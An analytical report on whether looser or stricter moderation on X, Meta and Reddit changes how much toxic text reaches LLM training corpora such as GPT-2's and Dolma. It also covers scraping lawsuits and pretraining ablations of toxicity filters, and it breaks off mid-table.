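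The same team mapped who retweeted hateful tweets by 6,168 users, each of whom had posted at least three such tweets. New links rose from 1,793 to 4,814 a day, while separate clusters formed more slowly. The team suggests that hateful communities were merging. The slowdown could also occur without any change in behaviour, because newcomers increasingly join existing clusters in a network that only gains links. The extra retweets also add nothing to a corpus that keeps one copy of each post.

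### Posts written and posts seen

On November 23, 2022, Musk posted a graph and wrote that views of hate speech were down by a third from their level before a recent spike. This need not contradict the researchers. If $N$ is the number of hateful posts and $v$ the average number of views each receives, total views are

$$V=N\,v.$$

When $N$ rises by 50 percent, $V$ still falls as long as $v$ drops by more than a third. A platform that hides hateful posts well instead of deleting them could therefore have more hate speech but fewer people reading it.

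Whether $v$ fell that far is less clear. X never published its method or its definition of hate speech. The main outside support comes from Sprinklr, an analytics company to which Twitter gave a list of over 300 slurs. Sprinklr found that in January and February 2023 toxic posts received a third as many views as other posts. Stray calls this apparent direct evidence that the policy worked, but it is weaker than that because it includes no earlier period for comparison. In the data from Hickey and colleagues, hateful posts already received about a quarter as many likes as ordinary ones before the purchase, and the ratio was almost the same afterwards. Such a gap could appear without any demotion if these posts came mostly from accounts with few followers. Twitter's later statement that labelled posts got 81 percent less reach than "healthy" posts has the same problem.

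Other evidence on reach points against the company. In *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?*, Barrie (2022) tracked 961 accounts that had paid for verification and were close to far-right networks. Adjusted for how much the accounts posted, retweets of their posts rose 70 percent after Musk bought Twitter, compared with 28 percent for other paying accounts. Barrie suggests that sympathetic users became more active, but can't rule out a change in the recommendation algorithm.

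Still, likes and retweets are imperfect substitutes for views. In 2023, when view counts were public, the rank correlation between likes and views was 0.61. A demoted post may also reach mainly the author's followers, who are more likely to approve of it, so likes per view could rise as views fall.

The dispute over views doesn't matter for most training data, because a crawler, the program that copies web pages for a corpus, copies a demoted post in full if it can reach the page. If moderators had deleted the post, a later crawl would have missed it. Replacing deletion with demotion therefore leaves more hateful text available for training, even if demotion fully protects users.

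Demotion can still affect a corpus if a developer collects posts from search results, because the collection will miss any that X leaves out. Michigan Public (2023) reported that when Twitter began hiding Russian state media from search and recommendations in 2020, their reach fell by 30 percent in a controlled experiment. The posts stayed up, so a program that already had their addresses could still copy them.

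Selecting posts by votes or likes also affects how much hate speech enters a corpus. Based on the weekly totals from Hickey and colleagues, hateful posts on X received 0.65 likes for every 10,000 likes on comparison posts before the purchase, and 0.84 after it. If a developer had sampled posts in proportion to their likes, the share of hateful posts would have been about half their share by number of posts, but it would still have risen by about 29 percent. (The paper's percentages for the growth in ordinary likes don't match its totals, so the size of the rise is approximate.)

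### Meta's changes in January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme, and it narrowed its rules on hateful conduct. CNN (2025) reported that Meta dropped a ban on statements that a protected group doesn't or shouldn't exist. Meta also began to allow arguments for keeping people out of military, police and teaching jobs because of their gender.

Meta also changed how it enforces its remaining rules. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), its automated systems now look mainly for illegal and severe material, and it relies more on user reports for the rest and requires more certainty before removing a post. Meta had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes, and it says it halved mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Removals in some categories, including hateful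 content and bullying, fell by up to half, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

Meta's main measure is prevalence, the estimated share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. In an AFP story carried by The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), a Meta spokesman said the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase in 2025. Prevalence has the same limitation as Musk's graph, because it counts views. It also depends on what the rules ban. If 10 of every 10,000 views go to posts that break the old rule, and a new rule permits posts that account for 4 of those views, prevalence falls from 0.10 to 0.06 percent even though the posts haven't changed. If views of the posts that are still banned then rise by half, prevalence is 0.09 percent, which still looks like an improvement on the original 0.10 percent.

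Even where the definition stays the same, the series is hard to interpret. These are Meta's figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce mistaken removals |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new training and procedures for reviewers |
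| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

Each report described prevalence as broadly steady in most areas, yet this figure tripled in eighteen months. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta attributes a further rise that spring to its efforts to reduce mistakes. But in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it attributes the third quarter's increase largely to changes in how reviewers label the samples, which would raise the figure without any new posts. Much of this material is also likely to be images and video, so the figure reveals little about text. Bullying and harassment are more often written, and Meta reported that their prevalence on Facebook rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07 to 0.07–0.08 percent.

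Independent researchers have mostly studied comments aimed at politicians. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of Congress. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, hateful comments from 6,900 to over 30,000, and bullying from 15,700 to 39,900. If the comments were split evenly between the earlier and later periods and no comment was counted twice, the abusive share rose from about 0.6 to 1.9 percent. If the later period had twice as many comments, the share rose only from about 0.9 to 1.5 percent.

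Such an increase in total comments is plausible because a new Congress and a new president took office in the same month that Meta changed its rules. There is no comparison group to separate the effect of the rule change from that of the political transition. Politicians' pages also attract unusual amounts of abuse, so the increase can't be generalized to Facebook as a whole.

The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, counted antisemitic comments directed at the 30 Jewish members of Congress. According to JNS, the average rose from 6.5 a day until February 4, 2025, to 29.9 a day afterwards. That is an increase of 360 percent, not the 500 percent JNS reports. The dividing date falls four weeks after Meta's announcement, on the day President Trump, standing beside Israel's prime minister, proposed that the United States take over Gaza, so some of the increase may well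 be a reaction to his proposal.

In early 2026 the League reported 253 hateful or extremist accounts and posts to Instagram, which removed 7 percent of them, according to Israel National News. *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a test in which the Nexus Project, a research group, opened new Instagram accounts. One filled with antisemitic posts within an hour of being used to watch similar videos. The League's result suggests that such material stays available to copy, while the Nexus result concerns what Instagram recommends. Neither result measures how much more of this material people now post.

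The change could probably shift Meta's text only slightly overall. Excluding mass spam, Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024, while users post hundreds of billions each quarter. If Meta had stopped all those removals, the extra material would probably have been less than 1 percent of the total. The new rules could matter more for particular subjects, such as transgender people, where they permit statements that Meta used to delete.

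### The missing data for 2025 and 2026

Research on X becomes scarcer just as the new rules take hold. Twitter cut off Hickey and colleagues' access to its data during their study, so their comparison sample for 2023 comes from one five-minute window a day instead of five such windows. Stray notes that access to a sample of all posts now starts at $42,000 a month, and that neither X nor outside researchers have published much on the amount of hate speech since mid-2023. The European Commission has fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, including its failure to give researchers access to data.

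Extending the old measurements will also be difficult once Perspective closes. Meta said in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would begin using AI to help measure prevalence, so its later figures may not be comparable with those from before the rule change. X and Meta both train models on their users' posts and could compare what people wrote, what moderators deleted and what remained, but neither has published such a comparison.

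## How posts enter, or miss, a training corpus

A change in a platform's text can affect a model only if that text reaches the model's corpus. Whether a post gets there depends on when someone copies it, whether the platform permits or fails to prevent copying, and whether the post passes the corpus builder's filters. Commercial developers rarely describe these steps, so the best evidence comes from two corpora that outsiders could examine. OpenAI used one to train GPT-2, which it released in 2019. The other is Dolma, an open corpus from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Both relied on Reddit, but a ban there could affect them in nearly opposite ways.

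### GPT-2 and the pages that Reddit users linked to

GPT-2's corpus contained about 8 million outside web pages, many of them news articles, that Reddit users had linked to. It did not include the Reddit posts themselves. OpenAI took a page only if a post linking to it had at least 3 karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. It also skipped links from a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits.

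Moderation can change a corpus built from Reddit links without changing the linked pages. When Reddit closes a forum, its members can no longer post links there. A quarantine leaves the links up, but fewer people see them and vote, so fewer links reach the 3 karma needed for inclusion.

Gehman and colleagues wanted to know how much of GPT-2's text came from pages shared in subreddits that Reddit had banned or quarantined. They had the text of the corpus but not the web addresses. They did have addresses for OpenWebText, a public imitation that other researchers had built in the same way from a different but overlapping period. So they looked for documents that appeared in both:

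1. They turned each document into the set of all its five-character strings. "Reddit ban", for example, gives "Reddi", "eddit", "ddit " and so on.
2. They measured the similarity of two documents, with sets $A$ and $B$, by the share of strings they have in common: $J(A,B)=|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$.
3. Comparing 8 million documents with 8 million others would take 64 trillion comparisons, so they used a shortcut called MinHash. A random function gives every string a number, and each document keeps only its lowest. The chance that two documents have the same lowest number is exactly $J$. Repeating this with 128 functions gives each document a short signature, and only pairs whose signatures partly match need a closer look.
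4. For those pairs they calculated $J$ exactly, and used 0.9 as the cut-off for a match.

They then used each matched page's address to find the subreddits where people had posted it, and checked these against a list of banned and quarantined subreddits that Reddit users maintained.

At least 2.3 million documents, about 29 percent of GPT-2's training corpus, had a match. At least 63,000 of these, about 0.8 percent of the whole corpus, had appeared in a banned or quarantined subreddit, including 40,000 in r/The_Donald and 4,000 in r/WhiteRights.

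This count is a lower bound, mainly because nobody could trace the other 71 percent of the documents. If those documents resembled the matched ones, the total would be about 220,000. The matching was also strict. Two copies of a page with 1,000 distinct strings each must share 948 of them to reach a similarity of 0.9, so an article that its publisher had updated between the two collections could easily fail to match. The list of subreddits was also incomplete. It still showed r/The_Donald as quarantined, so it must predate the June 2020 ban, and the count may omit forums that Reddit did not close until then.

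However, 63,000 could overestimate what a ban would have removed. The method shows that someone posted a page in r/The_Donald, but OpenAI may have found the same page through r/politics. A popular news story could appear in dozens of subreddits, so closing one of them would not keep it out of the corpus. For the same reason, the 40,000 documents don't prove that OpenAI left r/The_Donald off its list of forums to skip.

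Timing also matters. OpenAI used no links posted after December 2017, so Reddit's later decisions about r/The_Donald could not affect the corpus. Reddit quarantined the forum in June 2019, four months after the first release of GPT-2, and banned it a year later. For forums that Reddit closed before the end of 2017, the result depends on where OpenAI got its links. Gehman and colleagues note that banned subreddits disappear from the website but survive in downloadable archives.

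OpenAI's own list doesn't seem to have made GPT-2's corpus especially clean. Perspective gave 4.3 percent of GPT-2's documents a toxicity score of at least 0.5, compared with 2.1 percent of OpenWebText. The two corpora cover different periods, so this doesn't show that the list was useless, but trying to avoid offensive forums clearly doesn't guarantee politer text. Pages shared in banned or quarantined subreddits were more toxic than other pages in OpenWebText. At least 12 percent of the matched documents with a reliability rating came from news sites of low or mixed reliability, so rules about misinformation, as well as rules about abuse, could affect this kind of corpus.

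### Archives that copy posts before moderators act

A builder who wants the posts themselves, including old ones, needs an archive. For years this was Pushshift, which Jason Baumgartner created. It also supplied data for several of the studies of Reddit's bans. According to Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites, Baumgartner finished in July 2015 a 14-month effort to copy all of Reddit's public text, and then kept the collection up to date. An early release had about 1.7 billion comments.

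Archive Team says Pushshift copies posts in real time and does not return for later edits. If Pushshift copies a post within seconds, the text is in the archive before any moderator can read it. A stricter deletion rule would then change the website but not the archived copy.

But in the 2020 data that Di Lizia and Shevchenko used, the delay was two to three months. Both accounts could be right, because Pushshift offered both a live service and later monthly files. If a moderator removes a post within a day, a real-time copy will still include it, but a copy made two months later won't. A researcher who knows only that a corpus "used Pushshift" therefore can't tell whether it contains the posts that moderators removed.

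A builder can also use such an archive to recover links from forums that no longer exist. *Dataset Replication* explains how the research group EleutherAI rebuilt a corpus like GPT-2's from Pushshift's files. Its instructions include no step for dropping links from banned subreddits, but the process records every subreddit in which a link appeared, along with its date and score. A later user could therefore drop those links or count how many pages entered the corpus only through banned subreddits.

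EleutherAI also changed the voting rule by adding up a link's scores across all the posts that contained it. Suppose a link scores 10 in a forum that likes it and −8 in one that doesn't. Under OpenAI's rule the page gets in because one post has at least 3 karma, but under EleutherAI's it stays out because the total is only 2. Small decisions like this could easily affect which political material enters a corpus more than a change in the platform's rules would.

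Reddit ended this arrangement in 2023. It announced new restrictions on automated access on April 18, and Pushshift's copying stopped on May 1. A week later the existing archive also became unavailable from Pushshift, although others still share copies of the files up to March 2023. In late April 2024, Archive Team's own Reddit collection became unavailable for download from the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, because people were using it to train AI models.

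### Dolma and bans that reach back

Dolma contains about 3 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, with smaller amounts of computer code, scientific papers, books and Reddit posts. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, describe its construction in unusual detail. The Reddit part covers December 2005 to March 2023 and comes from Pushshift. To enter it, a post had to pass these filters:

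| What the builders dropped | Does it depend on Reddit's moderation? |
|---|---|
| Posts that moderators had removed | Yes |
| Everything from 26,123 banned or adult subreddits | Yes, for the banned ones |
| Posts that authors had labelled "over 18" | Partly, through Reddit's labelling rules |
| Comments with fewer than 3 votes | Indirectly, because a smaller audience casts fewer votes |
| Posts that their authors had deleted | No |
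| Comments under 500 characters, opening posts under 400, and anything over 40,000 | No |
| Text that classifiers rated as hateful or sexual, and posts with email addresses or phone numbers | No |
| Duplicates | No |

The first filter partly undoes the effect of early copying. Even if the archive has the text of a removed post, Dolma's builders leave it out as long as the record shows the removal, in effect adopting the moderators' judgement. If Reddit loosened a rule, moderators would leave up posts they used to remove. The records of those posts would show no removal, so the posts could enter the corpus without any change in the builders' procedure.

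An archive records a post's removal only if it happened before the archive last copied the post. The same is true of votes, and a comment has almost none in its first seconds. The records behind Dolma must therefore come at least partly from later copies, but a post that a moderator removed after the last copy would look the same as one that was never removed.

The second filter has no such limit, because it removes posts by forum name, whatever their date. Suppose that a subreddit opened in 2012 and Reddit banned it in 2020 for what its members wrote in its last year. The archive still has eight years of posts, and a builder who applies the list in 2023 removes all of them, including the posts from 2012 that broke no rule. A ban can therefore remove a community's older posts from future corpora, but not from copies that developers have already used. Reddit's 2020 ban of r/The_Donald came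 too late to affect GPT-2 but early enough to remove the forum's whole history from a corpus like Dolma.

The erasure can also affect forums that did nothing hateful. Archive Team reports that in May 2021 Reddit banned several subreddits just because nobody was moderating them, including r/FlashGaming and one whose name closely resembled that of an Android help forum. In February 2015 a software bug banned more than 100 forums, most of them adult, until Reddit fixed it three days later. Dolma's builders merged several sources that tracked banned subreddits, then added any subreddit in which more than 10 percent of posts had an adult label. If a source recorded bans without reasons, the unmoderated forums would end up on the list with the racist ones. Many of the 26,123 forums are listed only for adult content, so the total doesn't show how many Reddit punished.

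Some of a banned community's text can remain in the corpus. Its members' posts in other subreddits stay in, as do replies elsewhere that quote them. Soldaini and colleagues found that models did better when each comment was a separate document than when comments were joined into conversations. As a result, a reply can remain in Dolma after the comment it answers has gone. Copies of posts on other websites may also enter through the web part of the corpus, where the list of subreddits doesn't apply.

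Moderators, however, probably remove very little compared with the other filters. Dolma's Reddit portion has 377 million documents from more than seventeen years, which is less than a fifth of the 2.1 billion comments that Di Lizia and Shevchenko counted in 2020 alone. The length rule probably accounts for much of the difference, because most online replies are shorter than its minimum of 500 characters, or about 80 words.

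The length rule also makes it hard to apply the studies of Reddit's bans to Dolma, because those studies measured toxicity or slurs across comments of all lengths. A two-word insult counts as a toxic comment in their data, but Dolma would exclude it whatever Reddit's rules were. A looser moderation rule that mainly produced more short insults would therefore hardly change Dolma, while one that let a forum for long political essays stay open could add a lot of text with little effect on measured toxicity.

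Dolma's builders also filtered out toxic text. They trained two classifiers on labelled comments from Jigsaw, one for hate and one for sexual content, and removed text that scored above 0.4. This removed between 5.5 and 7.3 percent of the text from web pages. A stricter cut-off of 0.0004 would have removed 29 to 35 percent, and small test models trained on that cleaner text generally did better on standard benchmarks. The builders chose the looser cut-off anyway because they needed 2 to 3 trillion tokens, so the amount of toxic text that entered Dolma depended partly on how much text they needed overall.

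### Permission to copy after 2023

Since Pushshift lost access, developers who want recent Reddit posts have had to buy them or collect them without Reddit's agreement. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for a licence to train models on users' posts, according to CFi.CN's *Reddit与谷歌AI协议谈判遇阻 股价重挫近6%* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. OpenAI announced an agreement with Reddit in May 2024. Neither company has said what share of its training data comes from Reddit.

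A licence affects when a developer receives posts, as well as its legal position. A licensee can receive new posts continuously and decide how long to wait before using them, and a contract can require it to drop posts that users or moderators later delete. Licensed text could therefore reflect Reddit's current rules more closely than Dolma does. Openly available corpora can go out of date. The Reddit text in Dolma ends in March 2023, so anyone who trains on it will miss the effects of later rules.

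The Google licence may not continue. In July 2026, Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026) reported that Reddit was debating whether to renew it, because Google's AI summaries answer questions on the search page and reduce visits to Reddit. Bell (2026), in *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews*, reported chief executive Steve Huffman's complaint that "people don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit". A few days later, Reddit's shares fell 21 percent after it announced no new data licences, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Google's payments come to less than 2 percent of Reddit's $805 million revenue for the quarter, so Reddit could afford to lose them. If it did, Google's later models might have less new Reddit text to learn from, however Reddit moderated its posts.

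Reddit has also sued companies that it accuses of copying posts without permission. In its suit against Anthropic, which makes Claude, Reddit alleges that the company's bots visited the site more than 100,000 times and that the company used Reddit's posts in training. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, reports that Reddit filed five claims under California law, including breach of contract and interference with its promises to users about privacy. Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025, arguing that it was really about copyright. Federal copyright law overrides state claims that protect equivalent rights.

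In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to the state court. She accepted that Reddit's posts are probably the kind of work that copyright covers, but held that each claim involved something more, such as the terms on which Reddit lets bots use the site. Her order settles only which court will hear the case. She wrote that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, but she was relying on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits.

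AI companies have defended training on books as fair use, which is a defence to copyright claims but not to contract claims. If Reddit wins its contract claim, a platform's terms of service could keep posts out of a training corpus even where copyright law would allow their use.

A second suit concerns posts that companies allegedly copied from Google's search results rather than from Reddit itself. Reddit filed it in October 2025 against Perplexity, an AI search company, and several data collectors, including SerpApi. Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), by Mike Masnick, objects that such cases help companies charge for access to public information. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* and MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) report that the judge has let most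 of the case go ahead. While the case was pending, Perplexity stopped trying to use a law firm that had once represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

If these allegations are true, a platform's text can enter a model without permission, but Google's results affect which posts get in, because they favour some and omit others. Demoting a post could then keep it out almost as effectively as deleting it, as it would if posts were collected through X's own search.

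Reddit is part of a wider trend toward restricting crawlers. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) audited the terms of service and robots.txt files of 14,000 websites that supply three public corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. A robots.txt file tells crawlers which pages they may copy. In about a year, from 2023 to 2024, new robots.txt restrictions put at least 5 percent of all tokens in C4 off limits. Among the most important and actively maintained sites, the figure was at least 28 percent. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of C4.

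The gap between 5 and 45 percent shows how often a site's terms of service prohibit crawling that its robots.txt file allows. Neither figure measures how much text developers lost, because crawlers can ignore robots.txt and the restrictions don't remove anything from existing copies of C4, whose pages date from April 2019 or earlier. The restrictions mainly affect new text, so they weaken the influence of recent moderation decisions more than that of older ones.

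Access to Reddit has narrowed further since the audit. Archive Team reports that in June 2025 Reddit began to let users hide their posting history, which makes profiles harder to archive. In August 2025 Reddit stopped the Internet Archive from saving its pages, saying that AI companies had been taking Reddit's data from the archive. The block also removes a way for outsiders to check what a deleted post said.

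### What provenance tools can and cannot show

Researchers who have a corpus can search it. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues built tools to count and search the contents of very large collections and applied them to ten corpora (*What's In My Big Data?*, 2023). Someone could use such tools to find out whether a corpus includes a sentence from a known Reddit post, how many times, and in which documents.

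The tools can also count how much text came from each website, but only if the corpus's builders kept the web addresses. Elazar and colleagues could do this for five of the ten corpora. In C4, the most common site supplied less than 0.05 percent of the pages, so a rule change at any one site would have had very little effect on C4 through that site's own pages.

The more copies of a post a corpus contains, the more often a model trains on it. About half of the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the corpus behind Meta's first LLaMA model, were duplicates. The test for duplicates missed copies with even one changed character, so the real amount of repetition is probably higher.

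A post's absence is much harder to interpret. A search finds nothing whether a moderator deleted the post before anyone copied it, the platform blocked the crawler, a filter removed the post, or nobody ever wrote it. To tell these apart, a researcher needs an independent archive of the platform and a record of what each filter dropped. Even a post in the corpus may lack an address or date. In corpora like GPT-2's, the address leads to the outside page rather than the forum where someone shared it.

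The corpus that outsiders can search also often differs from the one that trained the model. Elazar and colleagues list a well-known model for nine of their ten corpora, but six of those models were trained on a different version. For example, GPT-2 was trained on OpenAI's original corpus, while the tools searched OpenWebText. For most commercial models, including those of the companies that license Reddit's data, outsiders have no corpus to search.

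The effect of bans is easier to measure in Dolma, because its builders published their software and the list of 26,123 subreddits, and copies of the Pushshift files still circulate. A researcher could run the same procedure twice, with and without the banned forums, and measure exactly what the bans removed. This would not show how users reacted to the bans, but it would isolate the effect of the corpus builder's decision to follow them.

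### How much a rule change could add to Dolma

Dolma also allows a more realistic version of the earlier dose calculation. Reddit supplied 89 billion of its 3,059 billion tokens, or about 2.9 percent. Suppose a looser rule raised the toxic share of that text from 2 to 4 percent. The toxic share of the whole corpus would then rise by

$$\frac{89}{3059}\times(4\%-2\%)\approx 0.06\text{ percentage points}.$$

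That is about 1.8 billion more toxic tokens, the equivalent of 7.5 million Reddit posts of average length, but only about six tokens in every ten thousand.

The 2 and 4 percent are invented, and the calculation depends on several assumptions:

- As in the earlier formula, Reddit's share of the corpus and the toxic share of everything else stay fixed, so no other site in the corpus copies the additional posts.
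- The percentages describe tokens, not posts, and apply to the text that remains after all the filters.
- The model trains on every part of the corpus equally often.

The last assumption is often wrong. The Allen Institute for AI's *Dolma* (2023) dataset page lists 79.9 billion Reddit tokens for a later version of Dolma. (The number of documents barely changed, so most of the difference from 89 billion probably comes from a different way of dividing text into tokens.) The institute trained its model on all the Reddit text but only half of the largest collection of web pages. Reddit therefore made up about 4.7 percent of the model's 1,715 billion training tokens, and the same rule change would have had a correspondingly larger effect.

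The assumption about filters can matter even more. Let $q$ be the toxic share of the platform's text, and let $s$ be the chance that a toxic token gets into the corpus, divided by the chance for any other token. The toxic share of the platform's text in the corpus is then

$$\frac{s\,q}{s\,q+(1-q)}.$$

If $s$ is 1, the filters treat all text alike, and toxic text makes up the same share $q$ of the corpus as of the platform. If $s$ is 1/4, toxic text is only a quarter as likely as other text to get in, and a rise in $q$ from 2 to 4 percent raises the corpus share from about 0.5 to 1.0 percent.

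| Assumption | Change in the toxic share of Reddit's text in the corpus | Change in the whole corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma as released, toxic share doubles from 2% | +2.0 points | +0.058 points |
| Later version, as the model saw it | +2.0 points | +0.093 points |
| Dolma as released, toxic text a quarter as likely to get in | +0.52 points | +0.015 points |
| Dolma as released, effect of Reddit's 2015 bans at their largest | −0.23 points | −0.007 points |

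The last row uses the earlier upper limit for the bans of r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown, on the generous assumption that all of the subreddits' posts would have passed Dolma's filters. Those bans could therefore have lowered the toxic share by far less than a doubling would raise it. To change the toxicity of a corpus like Dolma by even a tenth of a percentage point, a rule change would have to be much more drastic, or the builder would have to give the platform's text much more weight.

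## What toxic text does to a model during pretraining

The third premise of the claim is that extra toxic text in a corpus changes the base model. Researchers test this with data ablations, in which they train otherwise identical models with and without some part of the data. Removing a lot of toxic text makes a model write less of it. Results on the side effects conflict, and all the experiments change the data far more than a new moderation rule probably would.

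### Filtering C4 and the Pile

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They used versions of two public corpora: C4, which consists of web pages, and the Pile, which combines 22 sources such as books, code and web pages. To vary toxicity, they scored each document with Perspective and removed those above a cut-off. For one version of C4, they instead removed the documents with the lowest scores.

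They then gave each model prompts, which were the beginnings of texts, and had it write 25 continuations of each. A prompt counted as producing toxic output if at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, which is why the rates below are so high. The overall change in toxic output is the average of the percentage changes for harmless prompts, toxic prompts, and prompts about gender, race and religion.

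| Documents dropped from C4 | Share of C4 removed | Harmless prompts with toxic output | Overall change in toxic output | Change in recognising toxicity | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.8% | | | |
| Above 0.95 | 2.3% | 41.9% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 5.1% | 40.3% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 14.2% | 34.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
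| Above 0.5 | 24.2% | 30.0% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 39.2% | 19.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Below 0.06 | 7.8% | 49.6% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but also made the model worse at recognising toxicity, even after further training on labelled examples. Most of that decline was on DynaHate, a set of examples people wrote to fool classifiers. Platforms use language models to find abuse, so a model that has seen little abuse in training could be worse at moderation.

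Removing the most toxic 2.3 percent of C4 made no measurable difference. The 9 percent drop at the next cut-off is uncertain because it comes mostly from the prompts about gender, race and religion, where the share of toxic continuations fell from 3.9 to 3.1 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. Longpre and colleagues trained only one model on each version, so some of the differences could be due to chance. On the Pile, for example, the share of toxic prompts with toxic output fell from 88.9 to 80.4 percent at a cut-off of 0.9, then rose to 83.3 percent at the stricter cut-off of 0.7.

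In the last row, dropping the mildest 8 percent of C4 raised toxic output by 15.6 percent. This is surprising because the change added no toxic text and raised the share of documents scoring above 0.5 only from 24.2 to about 26.3 percent. Removing Wikipedia, which is only 2 percent of the Pile, likewise raised toxic output by 4.2 percent. If these results hold up, the amount of polite text matters as well as the amount of abuse, and a platform that drove away its most courteous writers could make a model's output more toxic even if it hosted no more insults than before.

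Longpre and colleagues also removed other whole sources from the Pile. Toxic output fell by 5.2 percent when they removed the pages EleutherAI had collected from links on Reddit, which made up 6.9 percent of the data. A Reddit ban would affect only part of such a collection, so its effect through links would probably be much smaller. Removing a group of sources that included chat logs, subtitles and posts from the forum Hacker News, about 1 percent of the data, changed toxic output by only 0.4 percent.

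### Removing toxic sentences or just removing sentences

Filtering makes a corpus both smaller and less toxic, and either change could affect a model. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) separated the two effects using very small models. BabyLMs are trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old may have encountered. The BabyLMs in this study learn to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Training one takes about 30 hours of processor time, compared with over 500 for BERT, a standard model of the same type.

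Classifiers flagged 3.39 percent of the sentences in the corpus as toxic or hateful, and a check of 200 flagged sentences found that the vast majority really were toxic. Trhlik and colleagues trained models on three altered versions of the corpus:

- In the first, they deleted the flagged sentences.
- In the second, Llama 3.3, a much larger model from Meta, rewrote the flagged sentences politely. The researchers discarded the few it could not fix, 0.42 percent.
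- In the third, they kept the toxic sentences and deleted an equal number of harmless ones.

Bias was measured by how often a model preferred a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicted the stereotype. Deleting toxic sentences reduced bias significantly and slightly lowered scores on tests of grammar and general knowledge. Deleting harmless sentences lowered those scores by about as much but did not reduce bias as much.

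The harmless-sentence control is needed to interpret the result, because deleting any text might reduce bias just by making the model less capable. Across nine BabyLMs, more capable models had stronger stereotypes, with a correlation of 0.83. The control shows that lost capability accounts for at most part of the drop in bias.

The experiment does not show which feature of the toxic sentences mattered. The control matched the number of sentences but not their subject, and toxic sentences may well mention women and minorities more often than harmless ones do. Rewriting the toxic sentences politely should have kept most of their subjects, and it reduced bias only slightly. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that Llama may have introduced its own biases. Alternatively, some stereotypes may have survived in politer words, in which case a moderation rule aimed at rude language would do little about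 them.

The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in graphs, and it reports repeated runs for an experiment on gender but not for this one. This experiment is still good evidence that toxic sentences can shape a model's associations. It can't show how rude a chatbot would become, because a preference for stereotyped sentences is different from a tendency to write abuse.

### Why a stricter filter helped Dolma

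Longpre and colleagues found that stricter toxicity filters lowered scores on question answering. But when Soldaini and colleagues tested Dolma's filter, the stricter cut-off generally gave better scores. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each and tested them on eight benchmarks.

One possible reason is repetition. The training settings that Longpre and colleagues list imply that each model trained on about 185 billion tokens, regardless of how much text the filter left. C4 contains about 175 billion, so a model would train on all of C4 roughly once, but on the text left by the strictest filter about 1.7 times. Dolma's web collection had 2.28 trillion tokens, so even its strict filter left plenty of new text. Longpre and colleagues suggest that lost data may explain their lower scores. But repetition is unlikely to be the full explanation, because they also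 tested a filter that kept documents resembling Wikipedia and books, and it raised average scores by 0.7 percent while removing 54 percent of C4.

Another difference is that Longpre and colleagues removed whole documents, while Dolma's filter removed single sentences and left the rest of the page. The more toxic documents in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as the less toxic ones and scored higher for quality. Many of the more toxic documents would have contained good text alongside a few offensive passages.

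Dolma's stricter cut-off was also so low that it removed about a third of the text, most of which was surely not abusive. The filter may have improved the corpus by removing other poor text that the quality rules had missed, perhaps advertisements for pornography. The benchmarks differed too. Soldaini and colleagues asked their models questions directly, while Longpre and colleagues first trained theirs on example questions and answers.

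No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear whether a looser moderation rule would make a model slightly better or worse at answering questions. The two studies don't conflict over toxic output, because the Dolma test did not measure it.

### Training on popular posts from X

C4 and the Pile contain little text from social media posts. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, used posts from X itself. They took four existing chat models and continued pretraining on posts from 2021 to 2023, selected from a public collection of 1 million. They defined "junk" in two ways:

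| | Junk | Comparison posts |
|---|---|---|
| By engagement | Under 30 tokens, with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes | Over 100 tokens, with none |
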